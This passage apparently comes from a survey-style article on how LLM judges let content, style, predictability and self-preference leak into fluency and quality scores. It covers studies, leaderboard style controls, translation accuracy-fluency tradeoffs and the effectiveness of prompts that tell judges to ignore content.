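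*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4's scores on SummEval favored low-perplexity text. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 had a lower average perplexity than those the experts scored 5. GPT-4 also gave lower scores when the source article had a high perplexity, while the experts' scores showed no such link. This link is hard to defend as a judgment of quality, because the summarizer did not choose the article's wording.

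*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared models with people choosing between two answers, and nearly all the models favoured low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more than the people did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why judge models prefer answers from models in their own family. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The study does not show whether predictability causes the preference, since good writing could be both easier to predict and better liked.

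Errors of meaning could affect a judge model's fluency score through perplexity. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), every model assigned higher surprisal to sentences with intact syntax but impossible meanings than to ungrammatical ones, although the two ranges overlapped a great deal. A judge that relied on surprisal alone might therefore score Chomsky's sentence below a sensible sentence with broken grammar.

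Two findings suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also still preferred English answers when perplexity was equal.

The other is in Hu and colleagues' data. A language model assigns misspelled words a very low probability, so a judge that scored by probability alone would have lowered the faithfulness score about as much as the fluency score. GPT-3.5 lowered the faithfulness score a fifth as much as the fluency score.

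### Too little difference in fluency

Leakage does more damage when the texts hardly differ in fluency. In the earlier model of a rater, the fluency score was F = f + μa, where f is true fluency, a is accuracy and μ is the strength of the leakage. If f and a are independent, the share of the variation in F that comes from accuracy is:

μ²Var(a) / (Var(f) + μ²Var(a))

If μ = 0.3, Var(a) = 1 and fluency varies as much as accuracy, leakage accounts for 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%, of the variance in the fluency score. If the variance of fluency falls to 0.09, that share rises to 50%, even though the judge's behaviour hasn't changed.

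SummEval is close to the second case, since the experts gave most of its summaries full marks for fluency. Texts from current models probably contain even fewer language errors, so a judge's fluency ranking of them could largely reflect something other than fluency.

Low variation among the texts explains why a small amount of leakage can dominate a set of scores, but not why leakage occurs. A judge that grades one text per prompt doesn't see the other texts, so how much they vary can't affect its score. Low variation therefore can't account for the 2.80-point drop, which comes from comparing scores for two versions of the same text.

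### From the judge's activations to its score

A judge may also assess fluency better than its reported scores suggest. Haldar and colleagues studied this by recording the internal activations of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, as the models graded summaries from SummEval. The fluency prompt left out the source article. The researchers compared the reported scores with the experts' median ratings on 320 summaries.

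They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose an expert gives four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2. The judge has put them in exactly the right order, but if disagreement is measured by squared differences, alpha is −0.47. (Haldar and colleagues used a related version for ordered ratings.)

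For coherence, consistency and relevance, the alphas were between 0.48 and 0.64. For fluency they were negative:

| Source of the fluency rating | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score the judge reported | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| Rating refitted from the judge's output probabilities | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| Probe on selected internal features | 0.558 | 0.600 |

The reported scores were mainly too low. Gemma 3 matched the experts on 13% of the full set of 1,600 summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, while a judge that always answered 5 would have matched them on 86%. Both models' rankings still agreed weakly with the experts'. The rank correlation between their unrounded scores and the expert ratings was 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

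Missing capital letters may be part of the reason. The prompt told the judges to look for capitalisation errors, and the SummEval summaries are entirely in lower case. A judge that followed this instruction literally would mark down almost every summary, which the experts evidently didn't do. Restoring the capitals and grading the summaries again would test this explanation.

Judges can be strict about form on other texts too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes an essay by a school-age learner of English that judges rated one grammar level below the human rating. Google's Gemini justified the lowest level by reporting errors in virtually every clause. The human raters may have been comparing the essay with other learners' essays, whereas the judges had only the descriptions of the levels. The data can't distinguish that explanation from a tendency to punish small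 errors.

The bottom row of the table comes from probes, which are simple statistical models that predict the expert's rating from a model's internal activations. Haldar and colleagues first used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries the experts had rated high, or on those they had rated low. That left 42 features for fluency in Gemma 3 and 60 in Qwen 3.5. They fitted the probes to 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320.

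The probes had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings, from which they could learn that experts usually give a 5. To allow for this, Haldar and colleagues gave the same training to a model whose only input was the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5. This closed about 82% of the gap between the reported score and the probe for Gemma 3, and 71% for Qwen 3.5. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how the judges used the scale. The remaining gap suggests that the activations contained information about fluency that was missing from the output.

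A probe shows that information is present, but not that the judge uses it. Some training and test summaries also came from the same system, so a probe might partly detect a system's style. Haldar and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that probes built for the right criterion did better than probes using the features for all four criteria, although the margins were small.

Research on grammar also finds that models represent form fairly separately from meaning. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used simple probes to read grammaticality from models' internal states. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested such probes on sentences with implausible meanings and found only a small loss of accuracy. Those sentences were implausible rather than false, and the models in these studies weren't acting as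 judges. Still, the results make it less likely that judges mix form and content because of an inability to tell them apart.

Haldar and colleagues also asked whether the judges represent the four criteria separately. They split the training summaries in half, selected features from each half and measured what share of the smaller set also appeared in the larger one. For the same criterion, the overlap was 86% in Gemma 3 and 83% in Qwen 3.5. For different criteria, it fell to 62% and 40%. The judges' representations of the criteria were therefore partly distinct but shared many features.

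Some of that distinctness may come from the experts rather than the judges. The researchers chose the features using expert ratings, which differ between criteria, so the feature sets would differ somewhat even if a judge's internal state were the same for every prompt. The reported scores were also grouped differently from the experts'. Gemma 3's fluency scores agreed most with its coherence scores, at an alpha of 0.53, whereas the experts' alpha for that pair was −0.17. Coherence may have influenced Gemma 3's fluency scores, or the two sets of scores may have been at a similar level.

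## When does mixing the criteria change which system wins?

Leakage changes the winner of a fluency comparison when one system writes better, the other has better content, and enough content quality leaks into the fluency score to outweigh the difference in wording. A simple model gives how much leakage this takes.

### The point at which the ranking flips

Let F be the true quality of a system's form, C the quality of its content, and λ (lambda) the leakage. (In the earlier formulas, F was the score the rater reported.) Form and content are on the same scale from 1 to 5, and the judge reports the fluency score

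S = (1 − λ)F + λC

With λ = 0 the judge grades form alone, and with λ = 1 it grades content alone. Suppose system A leads on form by ΔF and system B leads on content by ΔC. A's reported lead is then

S(A) − S(B) = (1 − λ)ΔF − λΔC

B overtakes A when this is negative, which happens when

λ > ΔF / (ΔF + ΔC)

Suppose system A has F = 4.5 and C = 3.0, while system B has F = 4.2 and C = 4.5. A leads by 0.3 on form and B leads by 1.5 on content, so B ranks above A when λ, the weight on content, exceeds 0.3 / 1.8, or about 0.167.

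| Leakage λ | A's fluency score | B's fluency score | Reported winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.20 | A |
| 0.1 | 4.35 | 4.23 | A |
| 0.167 | 4.25 | 4.25 | tie |
| 0.3 | 4.05 | 4.29 | B |

The closer the systems are on form, the less leakage is needed to flip the ranking. If A led on form by 0.1, the ranking would flip at λ = 0.0625. GPT-3.5 lowered its score by 2.80 points when facts were reversed. Since content can fall by at most 4 points, this implies a λ of at least 0.7 on those texts, though GPT-3.5 is an old judge and the texts were heavily damaged.

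If A led on both form and content, leakage couldn't change the winner, but it could make A's fluency lead look much too large. With true leads of 0.3 on form and 1.5 on content, λ = 0.3 would produce a reported fluency lead of 0.66.

### Why a larger test does not help

Adding test items reduces random error but not the error from leakage. At λ = 0.3, the expected difference between A and B is −0.24 regardless of test size. Suppose the difference varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 items, the average has a standard error of 0.2, and A still comes out ahead about 12% of the time by chance. With 400 items, the standard error is 0.05, so A almost never comes out ahead and the wrong result looks more certain.

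Leakage is much less of a problem when the two systems have equally good content. A's reported lead is then (1 − λ)ΔF, which is smaller than its true lead but still positive. At λ = 0.3, a lead of 0.3 shrinks to 0.21, and detecting it takes about twice as many items (1 / 0.7² ≈ 2.04). A developer comparing two models that state the same facts in different words can therefore tolerate a fair amount of leakage.

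This works only if the leakage is the same for both systems. Suppose both have C = 3.0, but λ is 0.3 for A and 0 for B. A then scores 4.05 and B scores 4.2, so the less fluent system wins. Something like this could happen if A tends to contradict its source and B tends to invent details, because GPT-3.5 lowered fluency scores far more for contradictions than for invented details.

### Style in verdicts on substance

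Leakage can also run from form into content, so that good wording raises the content score. If λ′ is the size of this leakage, A overtakes B on the content score when λ′ > ΔC / (ΔF + ΔC). In the example this threshold is 0.83, so a judge with leakage of 0.3 in both directions would get the fluency ranking wrong and the content ranking right. Content rankings are more at risk when two systems differ little in content but a lot in form.

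Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, looked for this effect in judges from 2023 and 2024. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of 500 questions in which a judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that the judge also said which answer it preferred on each of five criteria: completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness.

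The overall scores correlated almost perfectly with the style scores. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. The judge gave its overall preference and its five separate preferences in response to the same prompt, so its overall preference may have influenced its style preference. The models with better style may also have been correct more often.

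A second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues altered the top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, and compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered it by only 13%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since sarcasm runs through the whole answer while the factual error affects only one point. Many users would also reject an obnoxious answer even if it were correct. The judge may have missed some of the errors, so the low penalty may reflect poor fact-checking as well as a preference for style. Even so, a model that gets an important fact wrong in every answer should probably lose more than 13%.

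In the ranking, a small model with 8 billion parameters finished above GPT-4, which Feuer and colleagues attributed to its long, didactic and blandly polite answers. Across eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.81 with people's votes on a public website, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. The judge's scores seemed to follow popular taste more closely than measured knowledge, though eight models are too few for precise figures and the collections may test different abilities.

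### Research ideas in different styles

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested newer judge models on research ideas. Language models can produce these ideas easily, but testing them is expensive, so a judge model often decides which ones are pursued.

The researchers took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and used a language model to prepare 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making the text wordier, more confident or more visionary. Others changed the substance, by removing supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. Judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this under three conditions: without background reading, with papers from the idea's field, and with papers retrieved for that idea.

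The table gives averages over four general-purpose judges and all three settings.

| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to consider style first | Trained style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score from style alone | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.501 |
| Version with stronger substance scored higher | 50.4% | 55.1% | 75.9% |
| Plain strong idea scored above hyped weak one | 55.4% | 57.1% | 89.9% |

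Under the ordinary prompt, a weak idea presented impressively matched or beat a strong idea in plain language almost half the time. Ties count as failures here, so 50% is not quite the same as guessing.

Results varied widely between judges. Without background reading, Qwen3.5-4B scored the plain strong idea higher 94% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much older model, did so 1% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did so only 63% of the time, so a larger model was not always better. Leaving Llama out raises the average from 55.4% to 70%. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, so these rates may not apply to them.

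The 0.566 also needs care because it is the average absolute difference between the scores for a restyled version and a neutral paraphrase, so it includes any random inconsistency in the judge. Part of the difference may be justified, since clarity scores moved most, by 1.185, and a wordy, grandiose description may really be less clear.

The style detector is a small model that gives the judge a description of an idea's style and an instruction not to reward that style. It greatly improved the judges' choices between strong and weak ideas but barely reduced the effect of style on scores. A judge can also be little affected by style and still fail to favour stronger ideas. One specialised reviewing model, given papers from the field, had a style effect of only 0.078 but never scored the stronger version higher.

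Ji and colleagues also tested how style affects a shortlist. They ranked all 600 ideas in plain language, rewrote every idea in the same new style, and ranked them again. Membership changed by 4.6% in the top 5 and by 15.9%, or nearly five ideas, in the top 30. The ranking would have stayed the same if the style had added the same number of points to every idea, so these changes come from inconsistency and from the style affecting some ideas more than others. In practice, some authors hype their ideas and others don't, which would probably move more ideas on and off the list.

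Some of the rewrites changed more than style. Two people checked 320 pairs and found that 93.1% preserved the scientific substance and 90.9% seemed equal in quality. For the most heavily hyped versions, the figures were 87.5% and 82.5%, so a judge that scored those versions differently was sometimes responding to a difference in substance or quality.

### Statistical controls on public leaderboards

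If style affects every comparison, one remedy is to estimate its effect and subtract it. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced a style correction that August. The same method works when the judge is a model, and AlpacaEval, a test with an automatic judge, already had a similar correction for length.

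The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model m a strength β(m). Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how they added style to it. With one style feature, the probability that the left answer wins becomes

P(left wins) = σ(β(left) − β(right) + γz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ is the strength of voters' preference for longer answers. The regression can estimate γ and every β together because each model's answers vary in length, so its results when it writes more than its opponent can be compared with its results when it writes less.

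Suppose γ = 1, A's answers are three times as long as B's, so z = 0.5, and A wins 60% of the votes between them. A 60% win rate means the argument of σ is 0.405. Subtracting γz = 0.5 leaves −0.095, so A would be expected to win 48% of the votes at equal length, which puts B ahead.

The first version controlled for length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect.

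That list of features was incomplete. In 2025, Arena added emoji and emotional tone, and the rankings changed again, with Grok 3 falling and Claude 3.7 rising. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena measured tone with a language model instructed to ignore how positive or negative the content was. The correction therefore depends on that model separating form from content, and any effect of content on its tone ratings would carry over into the rankings.

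The controls have since become more varied:

- **Two sets of rankings.** Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.
- **Search.** Style had a different effect on answers with web search, so Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default there in August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.
- **Other biases.** In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It added corrections for a preference for the left-hand answer, and for an advantage to models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the chat.
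- **Loading time.** Scale AI's leaderboard, which *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes, controls for how long an answer takes to load, as well as for length and formatting.

### What the controls cannot remove

A regression can't show whether people like long answers for their length or for what the extra words contain. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and better. Subtracting the effect of length then also subtracts some real quality, so a model that explains its reasoning well loses points for it. Li and colleagues proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and content.

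The correction also doesn't adjust for features nobody has measured. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone made crowd workers miss factual errors, and an assertive answer can have the same length and formatting as a cautious one. Nor does the correction check whether claims are true, so it treats a true answer and a false one alike if they have the same length and layout.

Arena now also checks claims directly to produce a factuality ranking, described in its help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (last updated July 2026). It extracts the checkable claims from a sample of comparisons, has AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and compares the two answers' average probabilities. The ranking gives these results 25% of the weight and people's votes the other 75%. Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims by launch.

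The two signals correlated only weakly. As the weight on factuality rose, most of the models that people liked best lost points. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. A disclosed weight on factuality can therefore change the ranking just as leakage does, but readers know the size of the weight and can see the ranking without it.

A ranking on factuality alone would have its own faults, because a model that makes no claims can't lose on accuracy, however useless its answers are. Arena also concedes that its factuality checks are very pedantic. The factuality ranking is off unless users turn it on.

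A similar correction could subtract the effect of content from a judge's fluency scores. This would require a separate measure of content. If the same judge supplied the accuracy scores, and good wording had raised them, the correction would remove some real fluency along with the effect of content.

### Accuracy and fluency in translation

The ranking can flip only if each system leads on a different quality. This may not be rare, even though translation raters' scores for adequacy and fluency correlate closely, because that correlation comes mostly from comparing translations of different sentences.

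Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, looked at several translations of the same sentence instead. Annotators marked the errors, and each translation started with 25 points for accuracy and 25 for fluency, losing 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one. The average ratings for three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book" are below.

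| German translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

Each version is more accurate than the one before but somewhat less fluent. The first uses "gave" instead of "issued", which is natural but less exact. The last uses the exact verb, but in a past tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing.

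Over a whole collection of machine translations, accuracy and fluency correlated positively, at 0.392. Among translations of the same sentence, the correlation was usually negative. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups removes or reverses a relationship found within them. A likely reason is that hard sentences lower both ratings for every system and easy sentences raise both, and these differences between sentences outweigh the trade-off within each one.

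Lim and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. For a source sentence x and a translation y, probability theory gives

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x|y) stands for accuracy, because it is high when the translation lets a reader recover the source, and p(y) stands for fluency, because it is high when the translation is ordinary text in its language. A translator chooses among good candidates, which all have nearly the same p(y|x). For a given source, they therefore have nearly the same product p(x|y)p(y), so one factor can rise only when the other falls.

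The human ratings support this less firmly than the formula suggests. Annotators file each error under a category, and someone who calls "gave" an accuracy error doesn't usually also count it against fluency. For a given number of errors, a higher score on one quality then means a lower score on the other, which could account for some of the negative correlation. The sentences with a strong trade-off in the probabilities were also not the ones with a strong trade-off in the ratings. In a second collection, by student translators, the pooled correlation was close to zero (−0.085), so the reversal was less clear.

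In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single sentences to whole systems. They define naturalness as how closely a system's output, taken as a whole, resembles text that people wrote in the target language. A(N) is the highest accuracy any system can reach with naturalness of at least N. Raising N leaves fewer systems to choose from, so it can never raise A(N). They also argue that the most accurate system will almost never be perfectly natural, since its output would have to match native text by coincidence.

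Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett." The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps this but sounds odd. The proof doesn't show how large the trade-off is, and many sentences have a translation that is both accurate and natural. The proof also concerns the best possible systems, so a weak system can still improve on both qualities at once.

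Human ratings from a 2024 translation competition fitted this account. Accuracy and fluency improved together among weaker systems, but among the best systems, one tended to fall as the other rose, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Unbabel's system scored highest on automatic metrics, but human judges preferred others. Flamich and colleagues attribute this to tuning for an accuracy metric at the expense of fluency.

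As translation systems improve, comparisons in which each system leads on one quality should become more common, and only those comparisons can be reversed by leakage. Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against naturalness instead of reporting a single number, but the plot will mislead if the judge's scores leak. In the example from the start of this section, A is more fluent and B has better content. With leakage of 0.3 into fluency alone, B appears to lead on both fluency (4.29 to 4.05) and content (4.5 to 3.0), so the plot would not show that choosing B means giving up some fluency.

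## What do instructions to ignore content say, and do they work?

An instruction to ignore content can be one line of a prompt or a page of rules. The longer kind makes it much clearer what a fluency score covers. There is only weak evidence that either kind keeps content out of the score. When Hu and colleagues told judge models to keep to the stated criterion, other criteria affected the scores only slightly less. Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

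### One line or a page

The fluency prompt in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* excludes content in two sentences: "Assess ONLY language quality. IGNORE factual content or relevance." Anand and colleagues used a much longer prompt, of roughly 1,000 words, to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the fluency of two texts. Both prompts contain a definition, exclusions and a described scale. The longer one also has rules for difficult cases and allows ties.

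The long prompt defines fluent text as "grammatical, coherent, and natural to read" and restricts the judge to the form of the writing. The definition is needed to specify what to grade, because a judge told only to ignore facts and relevance could still grade humour or depth.

The short prompt excludes two qualities, while the long prompt excludes more than a dozen, including creativity, helpfulness, specificity, length and whether the text sounds human-written. A long list is useful because a judge could obey "ignore factual content" and still reward an answer for being thorough.

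Scale anchors describe what each score means. The short prompt has a sample sentence for each score from 0 to 4, while the long one describes the effect on a reader. Errors that make the reader slow down or reread bring the score to 3, and slips the reader can pass over leave it at 4. A 5 requires that "grammar, syntax, phrasing, and flow do not make the reader pause". This wording excludes a pause at "Baltic Sea" caused by wrong geography, since it doesn't come from the grammar or the phrasing. Anand and colleagues' instructions for human evaluation describe a 5 more loosely, as text in which "nothing makes you pause", though elsewhere they exclude factual accuracy.

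The tie option matters when two texts are equally fluent. If the judge has to choose, even a slight preference for true claims will decide the result. Anand and colleagues calculate the win rate as (W + 0.5T)/N, for W wins and T ties in N comparisons. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of equally fluent texts, one true and one false in each. If it must choose and picks the true text 80 times, the true texts' win rate is 0.80. If it instead declares 70 ties and picks the true text in 24 of the other 30 pairs, the win rate is (24 + 35)/100 = 0.59.

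When the judge in this example picks a winner, it still chooses true texts over false ones by four to one, so the tie option reduces the effect of this preference without removing it. The option also makes small improvements in a system harder to detect, because the long prompt has the judge give equal scores when a difference in fluency is tiny.

The long prompt also fixes the order of the work. The judge writes a sentence or two about each text, compares them, and only then gives the scores and a winner, which must agree with the scores. Hu and colleagues' preliminary tests on SummEval modestly support writing before scoring. GPT-3.5's fluency scores correlated with the experts' at 0.41 when it analysed the text before scoring, 0.37 when it explained the score afterwards, and 0.36 when it gave only a score. One worked example lowered the 0.41 to 0.31, while five raised it to 0.47. These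 figures measure agreement with experts rather than freedom from leakage.

### Rulings on difficult cases

Anand and colleagues' prompt has eight clarifications for cases in which a general instruction leaves the judge to guess.

| Subject | Rule in the long prompt | Mistake the rule should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An off-topic or incomplete reply loses nothing unless the text itself reads badly | Marking down a well-written answer to the wrong question |
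| Factuality | False, implausible or unsupported claims don't lower the score | Marking down "Baltic Sea" |
| Register and style | Informal, plain or unusual prose can be fully fluent | Treating a casual tone as bad English |
| Technical density | Jargon is acceptable in grammatical, coherent text | Marking down a scientific abstract because it is hard |
| Formatting | Well-formed headings and lists are neutral, but corrupted markup counts against the text | Rewarding or punishing layout |
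| Truncation | An abrupt ending doesn't count by itself | Marking down a text that reached a length limit |
| Minor slips | A few slips that a reader can pass over mean a 4, not a 3 | Adding up trivial errors |
| Ties | Similar fluency means a tie | Letting content or polish decide |

The rule on register was particularly important because the study compared assistants with the raw models they were trained from. Assistants write polished prose, so a judge that mistook polish for fluency would have favoured them.

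The rules are still unclear about coherence. Under the rule on factuality, a judge shouldn't take points off "The Danube, which never leaves Germany, reaches the sea in Romania" for being implausible. But the sentence is also incoherent, and the prompt lists abrupt incoherence as a fault if it makes the reader lose the thread. A judge could defend either a 5 or a 3. The short prompt has the same problem, because the benchmark's fluency score is supposed to cover coherence as well as language quality and readability.

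The judge must ignore relevance, but the long prompt ends with the user's request followed by the two responses, which gives the judge everything it needs to assess relevance.

### Mathematical notation and famous novels

Neither prompt has the rules needed to grade some texts. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied ways to stop competitors from training models on another model's written-out reasoning. They found that an existing defence sometimes left the final answer correct but filled the reasoning with meaningless tokens or switched it to another language, so they measured the fluency of the reasoning as well as the accuracy of the answers.

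A fluency judge for such text needs an instruction not to treat equations and typesetting commands as garbled prose, but the instruction has to be narrow. If the judge ignores everything that looks like notation, it may also ignore the malformed fragments the researchers want to find. Leakage would do harm here too, because a correct answer might lead the judge to miss the broken reasoning before it.

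A different problem arises when the judge recognises the text. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) used passages from 16 novels in trying to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. In their example, a model receives the opening of *The Fellowship of the Ring* and continues it word for word. A judge that recognised the passage might score the copy highly because the prose is Tolkien's, or mark down an original continuation for departing from the book. Either response would make copying look more fluent than it is.

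A rule against using recognition would cover cases where the judge explicitly identifies the book in its assessment, but it might do little about familiarity. A memorised passage is very easy for a language model to predict, and judges tend to favour predictable text even when they haven't been asked to identify its source.

### The Danube sentences under each prompt

The four Danube sentences from the start show where the two prompts let content affect the score. The scores below come from reasoning about the prompts, not from running a judge.

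| Version | Short prompt (0 to 4) | Long prompt (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and true | 4 | 5 |
| Fluent and false | 4, though a judge could argue that a good human writer would name the right sea | 5, because false claims don't count |
| Clumsy and true | 2, as for the sample sentence with similar errors | 2 or 3, depending on how much the errors slow the reader |
| Clumsy and false | 2, or lower if "Baltic" looks like one more language error | 2 or 3, with the same risk |

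The long prompt is clearly better for the fluent pair. Under the short prompt, "factual content" should cover the name of the sea, but the top score is for prose indistinguishable from good human writing, and good writers usually check their facts, so a grader could still take the name into account. The long prompt has an explicit rule that makes the pair a tie.

It helps less with the clumsy pair. In a sentence that already contains "is flow" and "reach to", a wrong name could be another language mistake by a writer with weak English. Word choice is part of form, so a judge that counts "Baltic" as a vocabulary error is arguably following the instructions. Even with careful rules, leakage may therefore be harder to rule out in poor writing than in good writing.

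Comparing the fluent false sentence with the clumsy true one is a harder test, because one has better form and the other has better content. Both prompts clearly require the judge to prefer the false sentence, so a judge that doesn't has followed neither prompt.

The prompts also differ on style. "The Danube goes through Vienna and Budapest and ends up in the Black Sea" is correct but casual. It can get a 5 under the long prompt, but might get a 3 under the short one, where a 3 and a 4 differ partly in style.

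### Four remedies that Hu and colleagues tried

After finding that reversed facts lowered fluency scores almost as much as spelling mistakes did, Hu and colleagues tried to repair the judges by changing the prompt. They tested four approaches:

- **An explicit instruction.** The judge had to base its evaluation only on the given criterion.
- **Errors before scores.** The judge first listed the problems relevant to the criterion, then scored the text according to their severity. The idea came from Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme in which translation reviewers mark and classify errors.
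- **Self-checking.** The judge wrote a first evaluation, checked whether it had kept strictly to the criterion, and produced a corrected version.
- **More background.** The prompt included the definitions of other criteria, so that the judge could see where each fault belonged.

Hu and colleagues report that the explicit instruction brought "only slight and unstable improvements". The other approaches helped to varying degrees, but none had a large effect in general. They give no figures for these results, so it is unclear how much the instruction reduced the leakage. Their conclusion adds that hints to consider or disregard specific problems had no obvious effect either.

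The more elaborate remedies could fail too. A judge that treats a contradiction as a fault of fluency will list it as a fluency error, and may approve the list when it checks its own work. A person reading the list can at least see the mistake. Supplying the other definitions seems more promising, because it gives the judge somewhere else to put a false claim, but it didn't solve the problem.

In the same study, the prompt for Prometheus, a small model trained to grade, already required feedback "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general", yet Prometheus separated the criteria worst of all. This is weak evidence against the instruction, since the model was small and had learned from grades written by GPT-4, but it shows that a judge can have such a line in its prompt and still mix the criteria together.

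Reversed facts affected GPT-3.5's grammaticality scores despite the phrase "regardless of its content and meaning". Three of the five versions of the grammaticality definition contain the phrase and two don't, which allows a rough comparison. Across the criteria as a whole, the type of definition barely changed the pattern of scores. The versions differ in other ways too, but there is no sign that the phrase made much difference.

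Hu and colleagues' human annotators did better than models with less instruction. They kept reversed facts out of their fluency judgments, although the detailed definition they used didn't tell them to. Explicit instructions to ignore content can fail with people too, as they did with Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers.

How much leakage an instruction must remove depends on the comparison. In the earlier example of two systems, the less fluent one won once leakage exceeded 0.167. If a judge's leakage is 0.3, an instruction must remove 44% of it to restore the right order. If it is 0.7, the instruction must remove 76%. A slight improvement would be enough only if the leakage was already close to the threshold.

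### Instructions about style

In an experiment on research ideas, Ji and colleagues compared prompts for the opposite problem, in which style affects a judgment of substance. Having the judges consider style first didn't help. Describing the style to them and telling them not to reward it reduced the average effect of style by only 11%.

The 11% may not show what an instruction can do alone, because a separately trained model wrote the descriptions of style. The result also concerns the effect of style on scores for qualities such as novelty and rigour. A judge might find it easier to ignore a grand tone than a false claim, or the reverse. Neither this comparison nor Hu and colleagues' unquantified one shows how much an exclusion instruction reduces the effect of false content on fluency scores.

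### Scores from prompts with exclusions

Without such a number, the next best evidence is whether judges with exclusions in their prompts give sensible scores. Some results from the short prompt are encouraging. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, GPT-4.1 mini scored the replies of three steered models. One steering method, RePS, learns from pairs of answers that do and don't show the desired trait. When researchers used it to make the models express a personality trait in a particular manner, all three followed the user's instructions less well, but at least one model's fluency score didn't fall.

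| Model | Instruction-following, before and after steering | Fluency, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.90 → 3.22 | 3.72 → 3.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.00 → 3.25 | 3.74 → 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.96 → 3.48 | 3.69 → 3.31 |

Gemma and Qwen gained fluency points, though they should have lost some if poor instruction-following had strongly lowered the fluency scores. The judge evidently didn't copy the instruction-following score into the fluency score. But steering may have hidden a penalty by making the prose more natural. All the scores also come from a prompt that included the exclusion, so we can't tell from them what effect the exclusion had.

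These fluency scores also can't be checked against human ones, because the benchmark's human validation covered only the score for whether the desired concept is present. For that score, the validation used 432 replies and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the judge and humans.

Anand and colleagues checked fluency. They compared assistants with raw models, and they also altered the assistants by removing one component of their internal activations, which made the prose less recognisable as machine-written. The judge compared 50 sets of three texts, and people evaluated 60 pairs. The figures are differences in average score on the 1 to 5 scale.

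| Comparison | Fluency, judge | Fluency, human | Relevance, judge | Relevance, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant minus raw model | 1.69 | 0.86 | 2.82 | 1.00 |
| Assistant minus altered assistant | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The judge and the human evaluation favoured the same kind of text in every comparison. The judge also distinguished between the two criteria to some extent, scoring the altered assistants 2.22 points above the raw models on relevance but only 0.81 above them on fluency.

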